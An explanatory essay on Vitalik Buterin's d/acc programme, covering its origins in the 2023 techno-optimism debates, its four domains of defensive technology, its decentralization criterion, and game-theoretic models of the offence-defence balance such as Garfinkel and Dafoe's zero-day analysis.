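# The d/acc map of defensive technologies and the priorities it implies

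## Where d/acc came from and the ideas it builds on

d/acc is a programme for steering technological progress, which Vitalik Buterin set out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants people to speed up the technologies that protect against harm, and to prefer those that leave power spread across many hands. The "d" stands for several words at once (defensive, decentralized, democratic, differential) and "acc" is short for acceleration. The programme takes in things as unlike each other as open-source vaccines, clean indoor air, hardened phones, cryptographic proofs of identity and the fact-checks that users attach to each other's posts on social media. Buterin sorts them into four domains of defence.

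Buterin came to the subject as a programmer. In late 2013, at nineteen, he published the paper behind Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers keep jointly so that no single company or state controls it. According to the publisher's note to *Proof of Stake*, a collection of his essays, the ambition was to do for everyday apps, organizations and society what Bitcoin had done for currency, replacing government and corporate power with power shared among users. By 2024 Ethereum had a market value of about $450 billion, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast interviewed him about d/acc that year. He had spent a decade on systems that nobody is supposed to be in charge of, which partly explains both the strengths and the blind spots of his map.

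### The quarrels of autumn 2023

The essay began as a reply to *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published on 16 October 2023. Andreessen argues that technology is the only perpetual source of growth and that free markets are the best way to organize it. Together, markets and technology form what he calls, after the philosopher Nick Land, the "techno-capital machine", in which prices keep falling and new ideas keep appearing. He wants to sustain it through accelerationism, "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and he includes AI in this. He writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He also lists "existential risk", the usual term for threats to humanity's survival, among the names for what he considers a sixty-year campaign of demoralization.

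The first of the "patron saints" listed at the end of the manifesto is @BasedBeffJezos, the account of Guillaume Verdon, who founded the company Extropic and co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces the movement's launch to a tweet in May 2022 by Verdon, then pseudonymous. Two months later, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave it a theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from thermodynamics, arguing that life emerged because matter far from equilibrium rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings. In practice, people who adopt the label want technological progress, including AI, to go as fast as possible. Verdon debated Buterin on a podcast hosted by Andreessen's firm, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, and a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) brought the debate to a wider audience that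 April. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats both e/acc and the charity-minded movement of effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's old impulses.

The term d/acc reached the general public through a boardroom fight. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. OpenAI had given a non-profit board power over a profit-seeking company so that the board could stop it from doing something catastrophic. Buterin thought the intention was good but the outcome was close to "an abject failure", because five people made a decision based on secret information and refused to explain themselves until employees threatened to quit en masse. He saw the same flaw in many other plans to save the world, which give a small group extreme and opaque power and rely on the group to use it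 wisely.

Buterin's own essay appeared on 27 November. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, put its length at about 10,000 words and noted how much of the manifesto Buterin endorses. His main evidence for the views he shares with it is a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as temporary dips in a rising line. He concludes that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm.

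He disagrees with Andreessen about whether technological progress needs deliberate direction. He argues that it took deliberate effort to make the air in rich cities cleaner than it was in 1952, the year of London's Great Smog, and to start the ozone layer's recovery. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and decades of public worry about the climate drew engineers and money into solar panels. In his view, the profit motive alone would not have led to either. He also draws on his experience with Ethereum, where the share of the network that relied on the dominant piece of software fell from above 70 per cent to under 45 because people worked to reduce it.

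Three drawings in the essay, based on a popular internet meme, sum up the disagreement. In the accelerationist drawing, a bear chases a traveller along a single road towards a bright castle, so only speed matters. In the anti-technology drawing, the bright castle is behind the traveller and a dark one is ahead. The third, which shows Buterin's view, keeps the bear but adds a fork in the road, so standing still and taking the wrong turning are both fatal.

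That picture appealed to both sides of the argument about AI. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, suspected that nothing else had ever earned approving reposts from both Andreessen and an account devoted to warning of AI-caused extinction. Buterin attributed this appeal to taking seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that the body set up to prevent this will become a world government that nobody can escape. In 2024 he put the chance of an outcome like extinction at 8 or 9 per cent, slightly down from about 10 per cent the year before.

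### Differential technology development

The idea of speeding up some technologies relative to others is about two decades older than d/acc. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He assumed that probably nobody can permanently prevent a technology that is feasible and promises large profits, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and therefore in what order. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biotechnology, this meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics first, and delaying biological warfare agents as long as possible.

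*Differential Technology Development* (2022), by Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors, turned this into a principle for funders and governments, and Buterin refers his readers to it for an explanation. The paper defines the principle as influencing the relative timing of technologies so that some reduce the risks from others, which they can do in three ways. A safety technology changes the risky technology itself. A defensive technology protects society from the risky technology's effects without changing it. A substitute provides the same benefit with less danger, as low-emission energy does when it replaces fossil fuels. In research on dangerous viruses, better laboratory containment would be a safety technology, a fast vaccine a defensive one, and an experimental method that needs no live virus a substitute. d/acc draws mostly on defensive technologies.

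Useful defensive technologies still need a push, partly because many of them are public goods. They benefit many people whether or not those people pay, so their makers have no natural business model. A vaccine recipe that anyone may copy is an example. Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that creators of technology capture only about 2 per cent of the value they create, and he takes it as proof that innovation is philanthropic. But if creators capture so little, an investor who compares projects by what he can capture will pass over some that are very valuable to everyone else.

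Buterin added a political condition to the older idea. He wants to shift the balance towards defence without handing more power to central authorities. Bostrom's and Sandbrink's definitions leave open who should hold the defence, so a sufficiently thorough police state might satisfy both. Bostrom later sketched such a state to illustrate what total prevention would take. Everyone in it wears a "freedom tag" that streams video and audio for machines to interpret. In *d/acc*, his revision of the programme a year later, Buterin (2025) uses that scenario to show where defence leads once its builders stop caring about decentralization.

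Buterin's first reason is that danger often comes from central institutions. He gives the example of Covid, where research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic (the origin remains in dispute) and the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. His second reason is that nobody can count on the right people staying in charge. He found e/acc's enthusiasm for military technology easy to understand in 2023, when American weapons were defending Ukraine, but he thought that as a general stance it depended on one government being moral both now and in the future.

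Buterin also describes what happens when a programme drops either of the other two commitments. Decentralized acceleration with no preference for defence is e/acc with more participants, and it leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe or to a strongman who offers protection. Decentralized defence without acceleration means slowing progress, which forgoes its benefits and rewards whoever cheats. He grants that slowing has sometimes worked, citing nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far. That example fits poorly with his case for decentralization, because it relied heavily on treaties and inspectors under a few great powers. Whether decentralized defence can match centralized defence depends on the case, and a reader who fears catastrophe much more than tyranny may reasonably put less weight on decentralization than Buterin does.

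### Why defence should favour free government

That condition rests on an argument about the offence-defence balance, which is how easy or cheap it is to do harm with the available technology compared with preventing that harm. Scholars disagree about how far anyone can measure it. Buterin uses "attack" very broadly, to mean anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel a need to react to. When defence is easy, fewer people die and less wealth is destroyed. He also thinks easy defence leads to better politics, and he cites geographical evidence for this.

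Mountains protected Switzerland's independence and democracy. They also protected the independence of the stateless peoples of Zomia, the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia that the anthropologist James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*. Buterin calls the open Eurasian steppe, where armies could ride in from any side, the opposite of a utopia of governance. He borrows a parallel contrast from the historian Sarah Paine, between maritime powers, which are protected by water, and continental ones. In his account, Switzerland and the island states are both easy to trade with and hard to invade. In the later essay, he argues that where defence is hard, the likely result is a war of all against all, which ends in rule by the strongest. Technology can provide the protection that terrain once did, so the task is to make the world more like mountains and rivers and less like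 the steppe.

The historical evidence for this is thin, because a handful of chosen cases can suggest a mechanism but cannot test it. Buterin also mentions that medieval castles complicate the pattern. They made defence easy but gave the advantage to the lords who owned them. Ease of defence evidently does not produce freedom unless ordinary people can afford the defence. That is a good argument for treating decentralization as a separate requirement from defence, and a reason to doubt Buterin's 2025 claim that the two "inherently" go together.

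He also applies the reasoning to central power in general. The Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away" describes how even a despot had limited reach and attention, so some places stayed free in practice. Modern transport removed much of the limit on reach in the twentieth century. Buterin fears that AI, which can watch and interpret at scale, will remove the limit on attention.

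A smaller case, from his own work, persuades him that communities also need defensive tools in peacetime. He advised Gitcoin, which funds projects around Ethereum through a matching scheme that gives extra weight to the number of donors. After an early round gave large sums to some divisive Twitter personalities, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that groups that can agree on what to reward do much worse at deciding whom to punish, and tend to end up with either a mob or a small board that decides for everyone. Defensive technology makes fewer such decisions necessary. Secure software reduces the pressure to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers, good tools for filtering and checking posts ease disputes over censorship, and a fast vaccine means officials don't have to go after people who spread a disease. This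 seems to me the stronger half of the case, since it doesn't depend on a theory about the steppe.

### The delay-or-monopoly polls

Buterin had some evidence that distrust of a central guardian is widespread. In November 2023 he asked people on three social platforms whether, if a technology were too dangerous for general release, they would rather have a single body monopolize it with a ten-year head start or have everyone wait ten years. He ran three polls on each platform, with a corporation, a government or a multinational body as the monopolist. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them. In the essay he presents the results as views on advanced AI, although the polls asked about a dangerous technology in general.

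The target was a set of proposals to put the most advanced AI under one international consortium. Buterin takes the results to mean that people do not trust any specific institution with that job. He wonders whether banning extremely advanced AI research and requiring whatever stays legal to be open source might be more popular than licensing schemes that favour a few firms. He had not expected such a lopsided vote, however, and he worried that people had come to underestimate the harm a decade of delay would do.

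The polls are weak evidence because the respondents selected themselves, largely from the audience of Buterin, who is known for building systems without central control. He concedes that each poll was small but argues that the uniform results make up for it. However, a bias shared by all nine samples would produce the same uniformity. The question also excluded open release, so the votes for delay don't establish how many people want delay for its own sake. The polls do show that none of the three candidates for guardian had much support among Buterin's audience.

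### The essays since 2023

Buterin has continued to develop the programme since his founding essay of 27 November 2023. *d/acc: one year later*, published on 5 January 2025, added tools for improving life to the tools for surviving harm. It also answered critics who thought the original too slow for AI, partly by proposing a temporary cut in the world's computing power. His essay of 24 September 2025 called for open and verifiable systems in health care, finance and government, according to ForkLog's *Ethereum Co-Founder Advocates for Open Systems in Healthcare and Finance* (2025). By ChainCatcher's summary, he reasoned that once people suspect a device might contain a back door, they fall back on asking whether someone they trust built it, so software, hardware and biotechnology should all be open to inspection, ideally by the users themselves. "Balance of power", published in December 2025,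 discussed how to keep any one centre of power from dominating the rest.

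## How the map divides defensive technology

Buterin first divides defensive technologies by whether they protect the world of atoms or the world of bits, his terms for physical things and information. He then divides the world of atoms by scale. The macro physical domain covers conventional defence and the infrastructure people rely on, while the micro physical domain, which he shortens to "bio", covers biology and, later, nanotechnology. He divides the world of bits by how hard it is to agree, in principle, on who the attacker is. He calls the easy cases cyber defence and the hard ones info defence.

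| Domain | What puts a technology there | Examples from the 2023 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Macro physical | Atoms, large scale | Anti-missile systems, satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains, self-sufficient settlements on other planets |
| Bio | Atoms, small scale | Vaccines, rapid tests, masks, cleaner air, early detection of epidemics |
| Cyber | Bits, easy to agree on the attacker | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, blockchains, zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else) |
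| Info | Bits, hard to agree on the attacker | Community Notes (fact-checks that users of X write for each other's posts), prediction markets (bets on future events), cryptocurrency wallets that warn of scams |

Here, "in principle" means that people would agree on who is in the wrong, even if nobody ever identifies the culprit. Hardly anyone doubts that a thief who empties someone's wallet has done wrong, or that someone who floods a website with traffic to knock it offline has. With a contested political claim, each side may sincerely see the other as the attacker.

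The designer of a secure phone knows what to keep out, so they can build the protection into the device. Buterin sees info defence as inherently more collective, because it has to draw on a large and sophisticated group of people to work out what might be true or which investment is a fraud.

Buterin asks whether people can agree on who the attacker is only when he divides the world of bits, although the question applies just as well to atoms. Both sides in a war commonly claim to be defending themselves, so by this test anti-missile systems have more in common with fact-checking than with solar panels. Buterin came close to this point in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He admired how cheaply Ukraine, which has almost no navy, had destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but warned that someone who takes up military technology because of Ukraine may face a completely different war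 in Gaza a year later. He therefore includes weapons on his map but gives them little support, and he calls resilient infrastructure the most underrated part of the macro domain. In bio, the question often doesn't arise because the threat comes from nature.

### Coordination and the survive and thrive axis

Buterin's 2023 essay treats coordination separately from the four defensive domains. After info defence, it turns to social technology "beyond the 'defense' framing", and Buterin admits that critics could fairly accuse him of shoehorning some tools into the category of defence. Defence, he explains, protects well-meaning people from badly intentioned ones or from nature, but some of the tools he has just described help well-meaning people reach agreement with each other. His main example is pol.is, software that finds points on which otherwise hostile groups agree. He calls such work "democracy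 acceleration". In the 2024 interview he again counted four big categories, and coordination was not among them.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin added an axis that runs from "survive" to "thrive" across all the domains. He thought the hopeful parts of the original essay had felt disconnected from the rest. One was a path to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) on which people keep control by merging with their machines, and the other was the passage on coordination tools. Safety alone doesn't make the world great, he wrote, because people also need some idea of what to do with it. In the info domain, Community Notes belongs towards the survive end because it was built for a hostile environment, while pol.is, built for a fairly cooperative one, belongs towards the thrive end.

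He justifies the axis by claiming that the same science tends to serve both ends. Solar panels and batteries supply clean growth and also provide power when the wider system fails. Zero-knowledge proofs protect privacy, which makes more data available to researchers. The small, cheap imaging tools that the company Openwater is developing might help treat blood clots and cancers, and might also be used in brain-computer interfaces, which link the brain directly to a machine. Prediction markets are useful whether people are cooperating or fighting.

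These examples differ a good deal in strength. A solar panel plainly does both jobs. The most ambitious example is a chain of conjectures that starts from viral persistence, in which a virus lingers in the body after the infection. Researchers suspect it as a cause of Long Covid, and there are some signs that it contributes to Alzheimer's disease. Buterin reasons that if this is true, clearing viruses from every kind of tissue may be key to solving ageing.

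The domains also depend on each other. Much of biotechnology needs people to share their data, and many will do so only if they are confident that it will serve only one purpose. Cryptography can provide that assurance. Coordination tools can help raize money for all the other domains. Buterin opens the 2025 essay with a scene set in 2042 that illustrates several of these links. A prediction market gives a 60 per cent chance that a new virus will cause at least 10,000 cases. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the virus. Someone with an immune condition has an AI assistant, running on their own device, that recommends only the venues with the safest air. The assistant relies on readings from thousands of other people. Cryptography keeps these readings private; without it, they could reveal where everyone had been. People also use filters and masks and stay at home, and two months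 later the pandemic is gone.

The axis makes the map less selective. In 2023, a life-extension drug would have qualified only with an argument that it protected people from something. If a scientific connection to a defensive tool is enough, many useful technologies qualify. The likely result is relabelling, which Buterin had already described to 80,000 Hours. He said that when he recommends something on his blog, people around Ethereum tend to redescribe what they were doing anyway as part of his vision, and he estimated the mix at 10 per cent changed behaviour and 90 per cent new narrative.

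### What decentralization rules out

A technology that fits one of the map's domains must also meet a second criterion, decentralization. To show what this criterion excludes, Buterin drops each of the programme's three commitments in turn and describes the result.

Without its preference for defence, d/acc is close to e/acc. He notes that some people who call themselves d/acc describe their focus as "OFFENSE", and that many more are excited about "decentralized AI" without paying enough attention to what it protects. Wide ownership alone doesn't qualify a technology for the map, because it doesn't stop a strongman where attack is easy. In the case of AI, it also doesn't resolve what happens if humans as a whole lose power to the machines.

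Without decentralization, defence can end in Bostrom's "freedom tags", but Buterin stresses that central control is a spectrum. He thinks people usually overlook a milder form, in which food and vaccine developers resist public scrutiny and closed-source norms let that resistance go unchallenged. On this view, a secret vaccine recipe falls slightly short of the decentralization filter even if the vaccine works. The filter therefore measures degrees of centralization, but Buterin doesn't say how much is too much.

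Without acceleration, people defend themselves by holding technology back. Buterin counts nuclear non-proliferation and European food, which he considers healthier than American food, among the successes of this approach. Requiring acceleration rules out policies such as degrowth, but it does little to separate one invention from another, because anything that someone is building meets the requirement. The map therefore sorts inventions mainly by defence and decentralization.

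"Decentralized" has at least two meanings here. Buterin asks for mechanisms for funding public goods that are both "architecturally and politically" decentralized. Architectural decentralization depends on how many machines or places a system runs on, and political decentralization depends on how many people control it. Several of his favourite examples are decentralized in only one of these ways.

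### Five technologies on the map

Buterin files Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, under macro physical defence even though it carries information, because it keeps people connected when infrastructure on the ground fails. He says it played a crucial part in keeping Ukraine online. In the interview with 80,000 Hours he wished for a "Starlink of electricity", meaning independent solar power in every home and village.

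Starlink is much harder to judge by the second filter. A user in a bombed town depends less on nearby cables but more on one distant company that can cut off the service. Elsewhere in the 2023 essay, Buterin warns against "weaponized interdependence", in which whoever runs a choke point uses it to gather information, manipulate outcomes or shut particular people out. A satellite network with a single owner is open to that, while a rooftop solar panel mostly isn't. The analogy with village solar power obscures the fact that political control over Starlink is centralized, even though its architecture is resilient. Several rival networks would reduce this difference from solar power. For now, whether Starlink belongs on the map depends on how likely its owner is to abuse its position, which can't be settled with any of the sorting questions.

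An open-source vaccine belongs in bio, but the second filter is also useful in assessing it. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a group that kills people in another country by withholding a vaccine. He thinks it obvious that this doesn't make vaccines an offensive technology, but it does make them hard to classify by their effects alone. Publishing the recipe makes withholding harder but doesn't guarantee supply, because some vaccines rely on biotechnology so complicated that only two or three places can make them. Buterin hopes for simpler vaccines that a village could print for itself and people could spray into their own noses.

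Nielsen doubts that openness spreads power by itself. His web browser is open source, so in principle he could rewrite it, but in practice he can't, and only a tiny fraction of people could. Similarly, publishing a vaccine recipe would do little to spread power if only two factories in the world could follow it. The vaccine fully passes the decentralization filter only if it is also manufactured locally.

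Community Notes belongs in the info category because people disagree about which posts are misleading. Buterin likes it because it favours notes that users across the political spectrum approve of, rather than building in an editor's view of the truth, and because anyone can inspect the algorithm. Although users do the judging, X still runs the system and could change it or switch it off. Buterin has suggested building something similar into browsers to cover the whole internet, which would reduce the dependence on one social network.

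A wallet that warns of scams is harder to place. Buterin calls it an intermediate case, because judging what counts as a scam is less subjective than judging a controversial social event but more subjective than judging what counts as a hack. He ends up classing it as info. How well it does on the second filter depends on who decides what is a scam. The wallet MetaMask keeps a database of scam sites and automatically blocks its users from visiting them, which works well as long as the people who maintain the list are competent and fair. Buterin wants such protection to be standard in wallets, or even in browsers. That would protect many more people but also give more power to those who maintain the lists.

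He has since described protections that rely less on such a list. MPost's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Multi‑Layered Intent Verification As Key To Strengthening Ethereum Security* (2026) reports his proposal that a system should act only when several overlapping signals agree on what the user wants. These could include a spending limit, approval with more than one key, and a simulation of what the transaction would do. A language model could flag unusual requests, but he insists that it should never decide alone. These checks compare a transaction with its owner's wishes, so they don't need everyone to agree on who is a scammer. That moves part of the problem from info to cyber, which suggests that a technology's domain can change with its design.

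Brain-computer interfaces fit the scheme worst. They are physical devices that work on the body, which suggests the bio domain, but their purpose is to carry information. In 2023 Buterin discussed them outside the four domains, as a step towards merging people with AI. By 2025 he was calling them "very relevant" to info defence and collaboration, because they might let people communicate their thoughts and intentions in much more detail. He also acknowledges the danger of reading and writing people's minds, and wants a security-focused open-source movement to take the leading role. In 2025 he said that the leading projects are proprietary. For now, the technology's defensive value is speculative, and it mostly fails the decentralization filter.

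Buterin writes that uploading minds to computers would be "the ultimate d/acc for physical security", since people could then protect themselves by making backups. If mind uploading counts as physical defence, the sorting questions alone don't exclude much.

### Other divisions under the same name

The programme's own events have not kept strictly to the four domains. In November 2024 the Ethereum conference Devcon held a day on d/acc. The description of the opening talk, *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), lists six areas: crypto security, public epistemics (how a society works out what is true), bio defence, neurotechnology and longevity, decentralized AI, and physical resilience. Devcon's advance notice, *d/acc Discovery Day*, pairs public epistemics with "social technologies", which puts info defence and coordination tools under one heading.

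Compared with the 2023 map, this list narrows cyber defence to what crypto contributes and replaces macro defence with resilience, so it no longer covers conventional arms. Neurotechnology and longevity are new, and two months later the survive and thrive axis provided a justification for them. The list also includes decentralized AI, but Buterin left it out when he recalled the day in a January 2025 essay, listing the pillars as bio, physical, cyber and info defence "plus neurotech". In the same essay, he complained that enthusiasts for decentralized AI neglect defence.

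Buterin returned to AI in February 2026 with more specific proposals. According to 林田's Japanese news report, *イーサリアム創設者ブテリン氏、仮想通貨とAIの統合論を公表*, he proposed four ways of combining AI with Ethereum under the d/acc label. People would use AI privately, through models on their own machines and anonymous payments. Local models would also check transactions and contracts for them. AI would strengthen prediction markets and group decisions, and software agents would hire each other and settle disputes on Ethereum. The private tools and the checking are recognizably cyber defence, and the help with decisions is coordination, but an economy of software agents is difficult to place in any domain.

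*The Will of D*, by a Taiwanese official who writes as mashbean (2025), starts from political purposes rather than threats and draws three paths to d/acc. Cypherpunk technology, in the centre, uses cryptography and protest to stay out of reach of governments and corporations. Solidarity technology, slightly to the left, uses forums and collaborative tools to help people govern themselves together. Sovereignty technology, slightly to the right, uses mesh networks (in which devices pass messages directly to each other) and censorship resistance to help a society survive and stay free. This scheme leaves out biology and gives coordination its own path. mashbean says that Buterin's later essay added the dimensions of individual versus collective and digital versus biological, but the only new axis described in that essay's text is survive and thrive.

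mashbean also brings a case that is close to the reverse of Starlink. Taiwan's digital identity wallet, a project that mashbean leads, is meant to put people in control of their own credentials, but the state is building it from the top down. "Is that still d/acc?" mashbean asks. Buterin's filter could apply to whoever builds a tool or to whoever controls it afterwards, and here the two give different answers. mashbean's own verdict is that the wallet advances sovereignty and has cypherpunk ancestry but lacks the tools of solidarity and a model of governance. That is more informative than a pass or a fail, because it identifies what the project is missing.

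The "critical d/acc" project analyzes d/acc's terms rather than the technologies. The d/acc research group's *Introduction* proposes examining each meaning of the "d", on the premise that open questioning will strengthen the ideas behind it. The group's *Note about this project's genesis* draws on the philosopher Spinoza and on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The note treats technology as something all organisms have, because they use matter to reproduce information. On that view, a skull and a house are both devices for protecting DNA.

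This raises the question of whom the defence is for, which Buterin's four domains leave out. The note concedes that including other species seems to conflict with Buterin's description of humans as "the brightest star". Its practical answer is that diverse ecosystems also protect the people who live off them, so spreading agency more widely can go together with defending humans. Neither text offers a way to sort inventions, so neither would help someone choose between an air filter and a hardened phone.

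## How to tell whether a technology favours defence

The map is only useful if people can tell whom a technology will help, and Buterin expects mistakes in classing technologies as offensive, defensive or neutral. He compares "defence" to "freedom", a word people find useful even though they disagree about whether a welfare state increases freedom or reduces it. In his view, nuclear weapons favour offence, while nuclear power helps people flourish and is neutral between attacker and defender. He also allows that a technology may play different roles over different time horizons. He thinks doubtful cases are a reason to understand the principle better rather than abandon it.

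This answer works well enough for an air filter or a nerve gas, but it is less useful for software that finds security flaws. Attackers and defenders both want such software, which may help attackers while it is crude and defenders once it is very good. If many of the technologies d/acc wants to speed up are like this, the doubtful cases are central to its agenda, and sorting them requires a theory of how the balance between attack and defence changes.

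### What the balance measures

In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, the war scholars Glaser and Kaufmann define the balance as the amount an attacker must spend on forces to take territory, divided by the amount the defender has spent. They were answering critics who said that the theory had no agreed definition and that nobody could measure the balance.

Sean Lynn-Jones gave a simpler version, in which the balance is 3:1 if a state has to spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this assumes the ratio stays the same as spending grows, so that $6 million would be just enough to defeat a neighbour that had spent $2 million. There is no general reason why that should be so. A wall along a whole border, for example, costs about twice as much as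 a wall along half of it but is far more than twice as hard to beat, because an attacker can go round the half wall. France left the Belgian border out of its Maginot Line, partly because of the cost, and the Germans took advantage of the gap in 1940. France might well have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

Garfinkel and Dafoe write F(A, D) for the success an attacker who invests A can expect against a defender who invests D. Success might mean territory taken or secrets stolen, and the investments might be dollars or divisions. One way to measure the balance between offence and defence is to fix the level of success and compare D with the smallest A that achieves it. Another is to fix the ratio of A to D and see how well the attacker does. Both results can change as D grows, so the same technology may favour the attacker at one level of investment and the defender at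 another.

They also hold that a balance exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that people use the term for different outcomes, including the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage, and the difficulty or inconvenience involved. A measure can affect one of these without affecting another. Keeping backups, for example, limits the damage from a break-in but does not make breaking in harder. The paper concludes that establishing which side is ahead is probably not very useful, since the goal in either case is to push the balance further towards defence. This fits Buterin's approach fairly well, but it still requires knowing which way a given technology pushes the balance.

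### How the balance changes as both sides invest

The most relevant example in Garfinkel and Dafoe is the hunt for zero days, which are software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. The American and Israeli Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear site exploited four of them in Windows. Attackers look for flaws to exploit and defenders try to find and fix them. Suppose a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random and independently. The defender misses a given flaw with probability (N − D)/N, so on average the attacker holds A × (N − D)/N flaws that the defender doesn't know about.

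Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds the same share of them, x. The attacker finds 100x flaws and the defender misses a fraction 1 − x of those, which leaves 100x(1 − x) flaws that only the attacker has found. The last column of the table shows the result when defenders fix only half of the flaws they find.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows | Flaws the attacker can use if defenders fix half of their finds |
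|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |

When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so more effort on both sides mostly gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once each side has found more than half of the flaws, their finds overlap so much that further effort on both sides leaves the attacker with fewer usable ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for "offensive-then-defensive". The ratio of the defender's work to the attacker's also rises and then falls. If the defender has found 10 of 100 flaws, the attacker has to find about 1.1 to expect one usable flaw, so the defender does 9 times as much work. If the defender has found 50, the attacker has to find 2 and the ratio is 25. If the defender has found 90, the attacker has to find 10 and the ratio is 9 again.

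The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that hunting for flaws does defenders little good, because an attacker is unlikely to have found the same ones. His argument holds in the first row of the table, where the defender's work removes only one of the ten flaws the attacker has found, but not in the last row, where it removes 81 of 90.

Technology can alter the balance between offence and defence by creating a new kind of conflict, by changing how far a given effort goes, or simply by making more effort affordable. Garfinkel and Dafoe think scholars have neglected the last of these, and they expect it to matter more as conflict becomes more automated, because an extra copy of a program costs so little. In 2019 people could still find software flaws that automated tools missed, but AI has since narrowed that gap. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if everyone had an infinitely capable open-source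 bug finder, every developer would run it before releasing anything, so the likely endgame is code without bugs.

The toy model gives the same result at that limit, where x is 1, but defenders have to get very close to it. An attacker often needs only one way in, and the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows falls below one only when each side has found about 99 of the 100. As both sides find more flaws, the defenders' position gets worse before it gets better. Buterin similarly distinguishes the end state, which he thinks may well be reasonable for defence, from the transition, when sudden jumps in technology tempt people to give up on diplomacy and take what they want by force.

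Arms races between states may have a similar hump. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. They do worst at an intermediate level of offensive advantage, where deterrence takes large armies and any war is a large one. With a very high offensive advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. If that is right, Buterin's claim that a defence-favouring world is better holds when defence has a large advantage, but a partial shift towards defence could leave some states worse off. The result concerns governments choosing arms, and it is weak evidence about viruses or scams.

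For simplicity, the model of zero days assumes that the two sides find flaws independently, that programmers add no new flaws, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe examine these assumptions in an appendix and find that diminishing returns leave the basic pattern intact. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might with similar automated tools, the defender does better. New flaws are a more serious complication, because in the long run defenders gain only if they find flaws faster than programmers introduce them.

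Slow patching worries me more. The model treats a flaw as harmless once a defender finds it, but in practice someone has to write a fix and every user has to install it. If only half of the defenders' discoveries lead to a fix in time, the attacker can use 100x(1 − x/2) flaws, a number that keeps rising until both sides have found everything. Here, the curve turns in the defenders' favour only if they fix more than half of what they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which looks at organizations that lag behind in security, similarly warns that OD-scaling is reassuring only if companies invest in defence, and that an attacker who spends something has the advantage over a defender who spends nothing.

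### Which contests follow the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

- Where the defender has full coverage of a point of attack, attacks there almost always fail.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- One gap is enough for the attack to achieve something, and without any gap it fails.

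Ground invasions fit these conditions. In one version of the model, a front has ten points, and an attacker needs a local advantage of two to one to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads out evenly, while the attacker masses at a few points. With one unit of force on each side, 0.8 units get through. That rises to 1.2 with two or three units each, then falls to 0.8 with four and zero with five. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies ran a long disinformation campaign about where they would come ashore, to keep the defenders spread out.

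Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles, each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A). If half of the interceptors work, the ship fires two at each missile, and every surviving missile hits, then 10 missiles produce 2.5 hits and 100 produce 25. Extra interceptors help against a fixed number of missiles, but if the attacker adds missiles in the same proportion, the ship takes more hits than before. The ship can't solve this by firing ever more interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way.

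That fits poorly with the map, since Buterin lists anti-missile systems as macro defence. An interceptor is about as defensive as a weapon can be, yet in the model a build-up on both sides favours the attacker. The model covers a single warship, so the result may not carry over to a city with layered defences. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms are more promising for defenders, because drones can hover, coordinate, and take on several attackers in turn. They therefore find it more plausible that a defender could saturate the air around a target, though far from certain.

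They leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Rob Wiblin's conversation with Buterin for 80,000 Hours suggests why these are hard to defend against. Wiblin argued that contests between machines may be neutral or favour defence, because a machine that finds a weakness in code can fix it almost at once. Nobody can rewrite the human body like that. Vaccines only train the immune system, which struggles to fight some diseases, such as HIV, so the first condition is in doubt. But as Wiblin added, cleaner air would give a lot of protection without changing anyone's body.

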